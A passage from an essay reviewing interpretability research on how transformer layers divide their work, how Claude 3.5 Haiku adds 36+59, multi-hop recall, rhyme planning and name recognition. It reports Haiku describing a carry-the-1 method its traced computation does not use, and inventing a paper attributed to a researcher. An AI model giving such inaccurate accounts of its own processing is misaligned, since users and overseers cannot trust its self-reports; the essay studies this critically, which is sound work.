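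This weakens part of the evidence for Lad and colleagues' third stage. If the middle layers already hold a fairly good prediction in a format the logit lens decodes poorly, the lens will show high uncertainty until the format changes. A gradual process will then look like a new stage. The problem may be smaller in GPT-2, where the logit lens works reasonably well.

Lad and colleagues found some evidence of interchangeable layers themselves. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they compared each MLP's output before and after a swap. In the region they assign to feature engineering, an MLP moved one place earlier produced output more like that of the MLP it displaced than like its own normal output, so it had in effect taken over part of its neighbour's function. From about halfway through the network, the MLPs were more specialised, and each one's output had little in common with its neighbours'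 wherever it ran.

Swap tolerance is also weaker evidence against stages than it may seem. Suppose ten neighbouring layers all help to build features and none needs the result of the one before. Swapping any two would do little harm, but the ten could still form a stage whose output the next block needs. Swap tolerance is evidence against a strict sequence in which every layer depends on the one before it. Testing for broader stages would require moving a whole block, for example by running the middle third of the layers before the first third.

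Deletion can understate what a layer does. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. If a layer normally cancels part of what the previous layer wrote, deleting the previous layer may also remove the need for that cancellation. The output could then change very little even though both layers had been doing something.

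### How models use their depth

Better evidence for a division comes from measuring which later computations change when a layer is missing. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, much larger than anything Lad and colleagues tested. They skipped one layer at a time and measured the relative change in every later layer's contribution:

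change in layer l = ‖cₗ − c′ₗ‖ / ‖cₗ‖

cₗ is what layer l normally adds to the residual stream, c′ₗ is what it adds when an earlier layer is missing, and the double bars denote a vector's length. A value near zero means layer l did not depend on the missing layer.

Skipping a layer changed the later layers' contributions considerably if it was in the first half of the model, and much less if it was in the second half. The effect on the prediction of the current token was about the same in both cases. The late layers therefore mattered to the prediction, but they worked largely independently of one another.

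The difference was sharper when the researchers skipped a layer only for the earlier part of a text and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping any layer in the second half of the network, except a few at the very top, had almost no effect on those tokens. Roughly, the first half produces information that later layers and later tokens use, and the second half turns it into the current token.

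Several other measurements changed at about the same depth. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half tended to cancel what was already in the residual stream, while those in the second half tended to reinforce it. Layers' contributions shrank around the middle and grew again in the last few layers. The main results come from only ten maths problems, but the same general pattern appeared in other Llama and Qwen models. The objection about formats doesn't apply to the skipping experiments, because they don't use the logit lens.

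A transformer's layers seem to divide into broad regions by depth, and the division at the midpoint is the best supported. The regions agree loosely with Lad and colleagues' stages, but Csordás and colleagues question one of the arguments for detokenization. Attention to the previous five tokens might fall with depth simply because later layers take in a wider range of text.

They also asked whether harder problems use more layers. A model that solves a problem in steps within one forward pass should need deeper layers for the later steps, because each step must wait for the previous result. To measure this, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect eₗ on later computation:

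depth score = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems, or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question. In another test, Csordás and colleagues erased the information held at one token position at a chosen layer. In an arithmetic example, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and the tokens for later steps did not stay important for longer. They conclude that these models process everything with a fixed circuit, rather than breaking a problem into parts, solving them and combining the results.

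That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The score used 20 examples per level and added up the influence of entire layers, so it could easily miss a small intermediate result that matters for one question. The finding also doesn't hold for all transformers, since small models that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends the work to Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It compares base models, versions trained to follow instructions and versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before answering. The models under-used their later layers regardless of size, training or task. According to the paper, effective depth still needs better-validated measures, so treating any of these scores as a count of reasoning steps would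 be premature.

### Comparison with parse, recall, check and compose

None of the four stages that Lad and colleagues propose matches a step in the account "I parsed the question, recalled the date, checked it and composed a sentence".

| Step in the model's account | Nearest stage by depth | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Detokenization and feature engineering | Joining fragments happens early, but word meanings in context are most readable near the middle |
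| Recall | Feature engineering | The same layers also build features that have nothing to do with recalling facts |
| Check | None | Late layers adjust probabilities, but nobody has shown that they compare the date with anything |
| Compose | Prediction ensembling and residual sharpening | These stages settle one token, and a sentence needs many |

The last row points to a difference in timescale. If the four stages exist, the network passes through all of them for every token of "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989". A user who hears "recalled the date and then composed a sentence" will probably imagine one recall followed by one act of composition. The model might retrieve 1989 before the first word and keep it available, or it might retrieve it only after writing "fell in". Layer deletion can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't track specific information.

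Checking is the step most likely to be wrongly matched to a stage in the network. A network can make "1989" more or less probable without testing whether it is correct. Residual sharpening and the late changes in confidence that Joshi and colleagues observed are therefore not enough to show checking. The wrong-date test would have to show that the late layers lower a date's probability because it is wrong.

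The model's account could still be true despite the poor match. Lad and colleagues' stages are kinds of processing that apply to any text, while the steps in the account are about particular contents, such as the event and its year. One content could depend on another in the order the account gives, all within a single region. Lad and colleagues also accept that several of their stages may operate in one layer and that individual tokens may take different routes.

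The division at the network's midpoint may matter more for whether a model's description of its processing can be grounded, because a grounded description depends on traces of earlier forward passes. Csordás and colleagues found that, on maths problems, the second half of the network leaves almost nothing that later tokens use. If the same is true when a model describes itself, it would have little information about how it made its final choice of each word, but might have more about what the first half represented. Their experiment did not involve self-descriptions, though, and a model asked to explain itself might use traces that it does not use when continuing a calculation.

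## Adding 36 and 59: the reported carrying and the parallel paths

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?", it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1) to get 9. They traced the computation behind the 95 and found a different method. This is probably the clearest published mismatch between a model's description of its processing stages and the computation it performs, although the evidence that Haiku doesn't carry is weaker than the evidence for the method they found.

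### Two paths to 95

The researchers mainly used a shorter prompt, "calc: 36+59=", and looked at the final "=", where the model predicts the answer. They described the computation in terms of features, patterns of internal activity that each represent a property, such as a number ending in 9.

One path approximates the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92.

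The other path handles last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for that combination of digits, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two paths together then promote 95, as in the idealised parallel account described earlier.

The ones digits therefore affect the tens digit of the answer, but the model doesn't carry a separate 1 from one column to the next. The rough path works with the sizes of 36 and 59 rather than the digits 3 and 5, so it takes the ones digits into account as part of each number's size. Its estimate has to be within five of the true sum for the answer to have the right tens digit.

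Lindsey and colleagues compare the 6+9 feature to an entry in a memorised addition table, which many people also use for single digits. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explain why the model needs such an entry at all. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold. If it read both numbers directly, its input for a+b would be u(a) + v(b), with one contribution from each number. Now suppose it were active for 1+4 and 2+3, in order to detect sums of 5. Whatever the values of u and v,

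[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too. The feature would then also be active for 1+3, which is 4, or 2+4, which is 6. So the model can't go from the two numbers to their exact sum in one step, and the lookup features supply the step in between.

### Reading the plots of 10,000 sums

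To find what each feature responded to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 and recorded the feature's activity at the "=" sign. They plotted the results on a square, with the first number along one side and the second along the other.

A feature that depends only on the first number produces stripes parallel to one side of the plot. A feature for a sum near 92 produces a broad diagonal band, because 36+59, 40+52 and 60+32 lie close to the same diagonal. A feature for sums ending in 5 produces thin diagonal lines ten apart. The 6+9 feature produces a regular grid of dots. An ideal 6+9 feature would be active on 200 of the 10,000 sums, half with the first number ending in 6 and half with the second ending in 6.

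A feature that signalled a carry from the ones column would also be easy to recognise. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so the feature would be active on 4,500 sums, forming a triangle in every ten-by-ten block. Neither paper describes such a feature in its account of 36+59.

The plots also helped Ameisen and colleagues correct earlier mistakes. They had labelled features from examples of ordinary text, and had mistaken a 6+9 feature for one that detected sums ending in 5. They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer concepts, for which nobody can list every possible input.

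The 6+9 feature is also active outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6 had to end at minute 45. They also found it active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model predicted that year.

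The researchers traced how Haiku produced the 95 in conversation as well as in response to "calc: 36+59=", and found the same input, lookup and sum features in both. They checked the conversation because Haiku might have used a different method there, one that its explanation described correctly.

### How an attribution graph is made

The diagram of the two paths is an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another on the way to an output. Anthropic's researchers do not build these graphs from the model's own neurons, because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated functions. Instead, they train a stand-in called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. In slightly simplified notation, it computes

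aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ aₖ, summed over all layers k up to l

xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, and the matrix Eₗ turns it into feature activations. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. ŷₗ is the stand-in's imitation of the MLP output at layer l, and the matrices Dₖₗ allow features from all layers up to that point to contribute to it. Training penalises errors in the imitation and also penalises having many features active at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token, and its normalised error is 21.7%.

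To study one prompt, the researchers copy the model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. Wherever the stand-in's activations differ from the model's, they add the difference back as an "error node", so that the final outputs match exactly. The direct influence of feature s on feature t is then

A = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

A graph can have millions of these connections even for a short prompt. The researchers remove the weak ones and the features that matter little, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then sort related features into groups and label them by hand.

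The stand-in can produce the same outputs as the model but work differently, so a graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing features in the real model. They report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

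The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one place to another. When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Error nodes have no explanation. In one disguised request for malicious software, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node.

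Graphs built with cross-layer features are also poor evidence of how many successive steps a model took. A cross-layer feature can write to many later layers, so a chain of similar steps may appear as one. On a prompt about countries and capitals, a graph with separate features for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer graph collapsed them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides the number of steps. The addition graph gives good reason to think that a lookup feeds a sum, but less reason to think that nothing happens in between.

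### Whether Haiku carries

Lindsey and colleagues tested the 6+9 feature on the *Polymer* citation by replacing it with a 9+9 feature. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature helps determine the last digit. But the swap can't show whether the model carries, because both sums (15 and 18) carry a 1, and a model using the school method would also have changed its answer to 1998. Lindsey and colleagues don't raise this objection, and they present the swap only as evidence that the feature has a causal role.

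A better test would swap in two digits that don't carry, as in the choice between 83 and 93 described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues do not report such a test, but they did disturb each group of features in the 36+59 graph by reversing the sign of its activity. When they reversed the features for numbers ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the rough path, including the features for a sum near 92, stayed mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features of the two numbers had the opposite effect, weakening the rough path and leaving the last digits unchanged, as should happen if the stages are separate.

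If the model carried, the tens digit should depend on the sum of the ones digits, so disturbing that sum should sometimes lower the answer by ten. The answers Ameisen and colleagues report do not show this, but they are hard to interpret. Reversing the "ends in 6" features led the model to confidently answer 98. That looks like the rough estimate combined with the last digit of 9+9, but the school method also gives 98, because 9+9 carries. Reversing the "ends in 9" features led it to answer 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, from 6+6. The 91 fits carrying less well, since the ones digits would have to add up to 11 for the tens digit to stay at 9, but Ameisen and colleagues advise readers not to rely on such patterns.

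Reversing the 6+9 feature itself spread the prediction over a range of about five numbers, roughly as expected if the model lost the last digit but kept a fairly good estimate of the total.

The experiments are not a fully independent check on the graph. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is "nearly forced" to match the graph, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The 6+9 feature weakens when the researchers reverse its inputs, but this barely tests the graph. The effects further along, especially on the answer, are more informative. To change outputs meaningfully, the researchers also had to reverse features rather than just switch them off, which may have put the model into a state it never normally reaches.

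On balance, the two paths are well supported, and the graph contains no sign of a carry. But a carry could have been among the features the researchers pruned, or in the part of the computation the stand-in failed to reproduce.

Mistakes also would not show whether the model carries or uses parallel paths, because a forgotten carry and a slightly low rough estimate would both make an answer too low by ten. Haiku got all the two-digit sums right, so there are no mistakes to examine.

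### How other models add

Several studies of open models looked for the method of addition using other techniques, and they did not all find the same one.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and three other models, and found many that each followed a simple rule. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others because of properties such as the first number being even. Each neuron makes a set of possible answers slightly more probable, and the correct answer, 158, gets the most support overall. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute in no particular order.

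The researchers could sort 91% of the most important neurons into types defined by such rules. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the calculations its rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other calculations. But they chose the types by looking at plots, so they could have missed a rule that no human would think of.

Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with this. The main difference is that the features they found form a sequence, from rules about the inputs, through lookups, to rules about the sum. "Bag" therefore seems the wrong word, at least for Haiku, whose arithmetic has stages, though they differ from those of the school method.

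*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes models as representing numbers on a helix and adding them roughly as one adds angles on a clock face. On a dial with ten marks, moving 6 steps and then 9 more makes one full turn and ends at 5. The final position gives the last digit but does not record the full turn, which is the 1 that a person would carry. The helix also has a component that grows with the number, which could supply the rough size. Ameisen and colleagues regard their precise and rough features as versions of this method.

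In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test of carrying. They identified separate groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a three-digit sum. Swapping the units group from one sum into another changed only the units digit of the most probable answer in 51% of cases, and it had little effect on the other digits.

They then introduced a carry. While the model calculated 347+231, which is 578, they replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12. The answer should become 582 if the units group passes a carry to the tens, and 572 if it doesn't. Over 200 pairs of this kind, the answer without the carry gained by far the most probability. A similar experiment with a carry from the tens to the hundreds gave the same result.

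This counts against the school method in Llama, but it doesn't support Haiku's two paths either. If Llama had a good estimate of 578 and picked the nearest number ending in 2, it would answer 582. An answer of 572 suggests that Llama works out each digit separately, with something else adjusting for carries. Baeumel and colleagues also conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. Their search may have missed it because they identified the neuron groups using only sums without carries.

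Baeumel and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time, so it must write the hundreds digit before the tens and units. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller, short-lived group for the tens and none for the units. They suggest that the smaller group may check whether a carry affects the digit the model is about to write. If so, Gemma, unlike a person, handles a carry without first working through the column on the right.

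*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) could easily give the opposite impression. Yan trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that four kinds of information became readable in order: the structure of the sum, then carries and the total, then the individual digits of the result, and then the answer token. The probes detected carries in all three columns almost perfectly by layer 19 of 32. The correct answer first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

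This sounds like the account Haiku gave, but the carries and the total became almost perfectly readable at about the same layer. If the model used the carries to work out the total, they should become readable at an earlier layer. Yan did not intervene on the carries, so the model may hardly use them, just as Llama 3.1 8B hardly uses the carry that Sutter and colleagues found in it.

### Which parts of the explanation hold

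Haiku's reply contains several claims, and they do not all fail in the same way.

| Claim in the reply | Evidence from the graph and interventions |
|---|---|
| It added 6 and 9 | Supported: a feature for this pair determines the last digit |
| It got 15 | Half supported: the result is "ends in 5", with no sign of the 1 |
| It carried the 1 | No carry found, but no direct test either |
| It added 3, 5 and 1 | Not supported: the rough path works with the sizes of 36 and 59 |
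| It did the ones first and then the tens | Not supported: the two paths run in parallel |

The claim about 6 and 9 is correct, but almost any explanation of the sum would mention those digits.

The study did not test grounding, because the researchers traced how the model produced the 95 in the conversation but not how it produced the explanation that followed. They could have traced the word "carried" in the same way to see whether the addition features influenced it. They could also have swapped the lookup feature and asked the question again. The explanation is mostly inaccurate and most likely imitates school arithmetic, but nobody has shown that the features that produced the answer had no effect on it.

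### Why the explanation and the method differ

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned its explanation from people's descriptions of addition, but it learned to add through training that adjusts the network towards whatever method produces correct predictions. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the method. They conclude that Haiku has no "metacognitive" insight into this capability.

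If so, the opposite mismatch should also occur, where a model explains a method that it fails to carry out. In an example from *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and calculated the difference as 0.21. But when Zhang asked how to compare decimals, it gave the correct procedure, used the same two numbers as an illustration and concluded that 9.90 was larger.

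Haiku reached a correct answer by a method it didn't describe, while Sonnet 4 described a correct method but got the answer wrong. Both models gave good explanations that poorly reflected what they had done. Zhang argues that explaining and executing depend on separate pathways in the network, and calls the result "computational split-brain syndrome".

The behaviour is good evidence that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other, but not that they use separate pathways. When Sonnet 4 explained the procedure, it also wrote out the steps of the comparison, and it may have succeeded because it could read those steps as it went along. Zhang's evidence about the network itself relies on two-dimensional projections of its activity, which Zhang accepts may miss relevant structure. Haiku's perfect score on two-digit sums shows that a combination of approximations can be completely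 reliable within a limited range. This counts against Zhang's claim that transformers cannot carry out exact operations reliably because they can only approximate them.

Haiku's reply can be read more charitably as a justification of its answer. "How did you get that?" can be a request for one, and a pupil who guessed correctly might well respond by showing the working. The reply correctly shows that 36+59 is 95. The request to be brief may also have encouraged a familiar summary.

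This reading is somewhat plausible, because the researchers report only one wording of the question and did not ask Haiku to distinguish the method it would teach from the one its network had used. But the reply was in the first person and the past tense, and it would have misled a user who wanted to know what the model had done. So even if Haiku was justifying its answer, the reply is unreliable as a report. The charitable reading matters mainly for judging the model's abilities, because a model that justifies its answer when asked one question might still report its method more accurately when asked another.

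The two Anthropic papers do not show how newer models would respond, but other groups can now investigate this, at least in models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for several popular open models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later collected replications and extensions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

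Anyone repeating the test would need to check whether a model's description is grounded in its own computation, as well as whether the description is accurate. Models trained after March 2025 may have had accounts of this case in their training data, and could describe a rough path and a last-digit path because they had learned from those accounts that language models add this way.

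## Steps taken before a word is written: a capital, a rhyme and a familiar name

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 when it added 36 and 59, although its attribution graph contained no sign of a carry. In three other cases from the same 2025 study, Haiku named a state capital, ended a line of verse with a rhyme, and declined to answer a question about someone it didn't recognise. Here Lindsey and colleagues did find intermediate steps that resemble what a person might describe. They don't report asking Haiku to explain itself, so a reader can only guess what it would have said.

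### The state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but a model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital features together promoted "Austin".

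Lindsey and colleagues tested this by inhibiting one group of features at a time, reversing its activity as in the addition experiments. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results are close to a double dissociation, because representing the state and preparing to name a capital could each be disrupted while leaving the other largely intact.

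The researchers also replaced the intermediate result. They found features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, then activated them in the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed stronger activation. The Texas features therefore served as an intermediate stage, because later computation found the capital of whichever place the researchers supplied.

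But the graph also contained direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, which bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Let D be the support for "Austin" that comes directly from Dallas and T the support that comes through Texas, and suppose that the two simply add up. If the researchers set the Texas features to −m times their normal activity, Austin's support becomes D − mT. If the California features give Sacramento support C, the answer changes to Sacramento when

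C > D − mT

If D is 3, T is 2 and m is 2, the right-hand side is −1. Even weak support for Sacramento would then be enough, although the shortcut normally contributes more than the Texas step. A more informative test would set the Texas features to zero and add nothing. If the model still answered "Austin", the shortcut would be sufficient on its own.

If someone asked Haiku how it got the answer, it would probably reply that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. That explanation would be accurate but incomplete. The model did represent Texas and use it, but it also had another route to the same answer, so it might have answered correctly without the Texas step. The explanation also leaves out that the model was preparing to name a capital while it was still working out the state.

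The explanation could easily come from general knowledge. The prompt mentions a state and its capital, so anyone who knows American geography could fill in the two steps without seeing the computation. To test grounding, an experimenter could ask for an explanation after the California swap and, as in the addition example, compare it with the one the model gives when someone writes "Sacramento" into the conversation instead.

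### How often models use the intermediate step

Dallas is a single example, and broader studies of two-step recall have produced mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) used prompts such as one asking for the mother of a singer who was described but not named. In about 70% of cases, rewording a prompt to include such a description made the singer's name more prominent in the later layers. When the researchers strengthened this internal recall, the answer moved closer to the information the model had stored about the singer's mother 60% of the time. A change with no systematic effect would presumably do this about half the time, so the evidence for the second step was fairly weak.

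Models in such studies may have memorised the answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No earlier text could have linked this Kevin to Python's creator, so the model must have combined the invented fact with one it already knew. This shows that models can take two steps silently, but not how often they do so when a shortcut is available.

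Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave Llama 3 3B a series of two-step tasks and used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite became prominent partway through the network. For "bogus", the steps are "authentic" and then "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even if it got the year right.

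Each example's score is 1/rank, where rank is the intermediate answer's best rank at any layer. A score of at least 0.5 means the intermediate answer ranked first or second at some layer, and a score below 0.1 means it never reached the top ten. Across all the tasks, 82% of examples fell into one of these two groups. The model therefore seems to have two distinct ways of answering, one through the intermediate step and one directly.

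The logit lens can miss information stored in another format, as the tuned lens research showed. But Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method, and an intervention on the intermediate answers also supported those results. The model used the direct route more often when adding the same shift to each input's vector gave roughly the vector for its answer. The route it used was only weakly related to whether it got a task right.

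A model's self-report about the film question would very likely be that it identified the director and then recalled the birth year. The same kind of explanation would be right for the Spanish word but apparently wrong for the film, and a correct answer wouldn't reveal the difference. The Dallas case may also be unusually favourable to the two-step account, because its prompt states both relations. Khandelwal and Pavlick usually showed the model only examples of inputs and outputs, to avoid encouraging it to use the intermediate step.

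Models also often fail to combine facts they can recall separately. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, with written reasoning switched off, on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It included a question only if the model could answer each part separately, and excluded questions whose starting point and answer were directly linked in the Wikidata database. Three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, combined two facts only 37 to 64% of the time, and four or more facts at most 12% of the time.

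The same models combined two facts perfectly when both were in the prompt, even with invented names for everything and 16 irrelevant chains mixed in. So, at least for short chains, the models seem to have difficulty using facts from memory. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can follow data through five or six steps without written reasoning, but it tests looking things up, which may be much easier than recalling them.

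In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the failures. They trained small eight-layer transformers on artificial facts of the form "A is related to B". The models learned every fact individually but saw only some of them combined. Later, the models could make new combinations if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, but they always failed if they had seen that fact only on its own.

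By layer 5, these models had formed a usable representation of the entity linking the two facts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a representation of the same entity taken from a different fact, well-trained models still gave the right answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the upper layers. When a model answers a single question, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to convert it into an output, not to look up a further fact about the linking entity.

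A small model trained on symbols may differ from Haiku, but the result distinguishes a model's claim that it identified the intermediate entity from its claim that it used that entity to find the answer. When a model gets a two-step question wrong, the first claim could be true even if the second is false.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token between the two lines, before Haiku had written any of the second. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which in turn activated the two candidates. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

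Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline made the line end in "habit". Injecting a feature for "green" made it end in "green", which made sense but didn't rhyme. The researchers then tried suppressing both candidates and injecting "green" at one token after another, and this changed the final word only at the newline.

The candidate words also shaped the rest of the line. When the researchers traced why Haiku had written "like", they found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for making comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model used a different transition that suited "habit". This is better evidence of planning than the rhyme itself, because a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would not fit the earlier words to it.

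Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or their stand-in for the model may have lacked features for the words it planned. In a separate test on a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, injecting "green" changed the model's line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

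The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers inserted. It doesn't mean that Haiku plans 70% of its rhymes, and no figure in the study shows how often it does.

### Planning in other models

Attempts to reproduce the rhyme result in open models have had mixed success. One difficulty is that changing the activations at the last word of the first line will alter the rhyme even in a model that doesn't plan ahead, since it still uses that word to generate the rhyme at the end of the second line. An effect from changing the activations at the newline, or an effect on words in the middle of the second line, is therefore more informative.

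In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the sampled lines to the other rhyme, although they tested only five pairs of prompts. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models.

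Most of these models represented the rhyme at the newline but did not use it there, and kept relying on the last word of the first line. Gemma-3-27B also relied on that word in its early layers, but switched to the newline around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from that word to the newline.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the effect in four much smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Haiku, his interventions worked at one position, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme. When he injected a rhyme word at the newline and let the model write the whole line, that word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

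Jacopin then replaced all of the model's activations at the newline with those from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He could not build attribution graphs for these models, so he looked for features that directly promote rhyme words, and might have missed a plan stored in another form. Replacing all the activations avoids this weakness, so it is his strongest evidence. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on how far the Haiku finding extends and does not claim to refute it.

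Model size probably affects planning, but the studies disagree about how much. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Hanna and Ameisen, reports that changing rhyme features at the end of the first line altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found no use of the newline in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion. Both findings could be right if these models store their plan at the rhyme word and not at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. It also examines planning outside poetry, such as whether a model writes "an" because it has already selected a noun that needs it.

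A language model asked to explain its couplet would probably say it thought of a rhyming word first and then wrote a line leading up to it. That is close to what the researchers found when Haiku rhymed with "rabbit". The explanation may also fit Gemma-3-27B, but it is more doubtful for Llama-3.1-70B and probably wrong for Jacopin's small models. All of these models could give the same explanation, because guides to writing verse recommend this method and a reader could suggest it after seeing the finished poem.

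Rejected candidates offer a better test because they don't appear in the text. An experimenter could activate an unlikely rhyme at the newline, weakly enough that the line still ended in "rabbit", and then ask the model which other words it had considered. The answer "habit" would prove little because it is an obvious rhyme for "grab it". But if the model named the unlikely word much more often with the intervention than without it, inferring the plan from the poem could not explain the difference.

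### Recognising a familiar name

Models' descriptions of how they answer questions often include a stage of checking whether they know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found something related when they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. It apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

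In the graph for Batkin, a group of "can't answer" features pushed the model towards an apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated this group, so the model apparently defaults to declining. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect. These name features also seem to be active by default when a name appears, until something suppresses them.

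Jordan's name provided that suppression by activating features for known people and known answers, which inhibited both the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features. The word "sport" made the model more likely to name a sport in both cases. With Batkin, the tendency to apologize was stronger, but Jordan's name suppressed that tendency, so the model named a sport.

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the same features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave evasive replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. The interventions also generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the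 mechanism.

In ordinary use, the mechanism can also let the model answer a question when it doesn't know the answer. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because Haiku recognised his name. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Without any intervention, it declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors.

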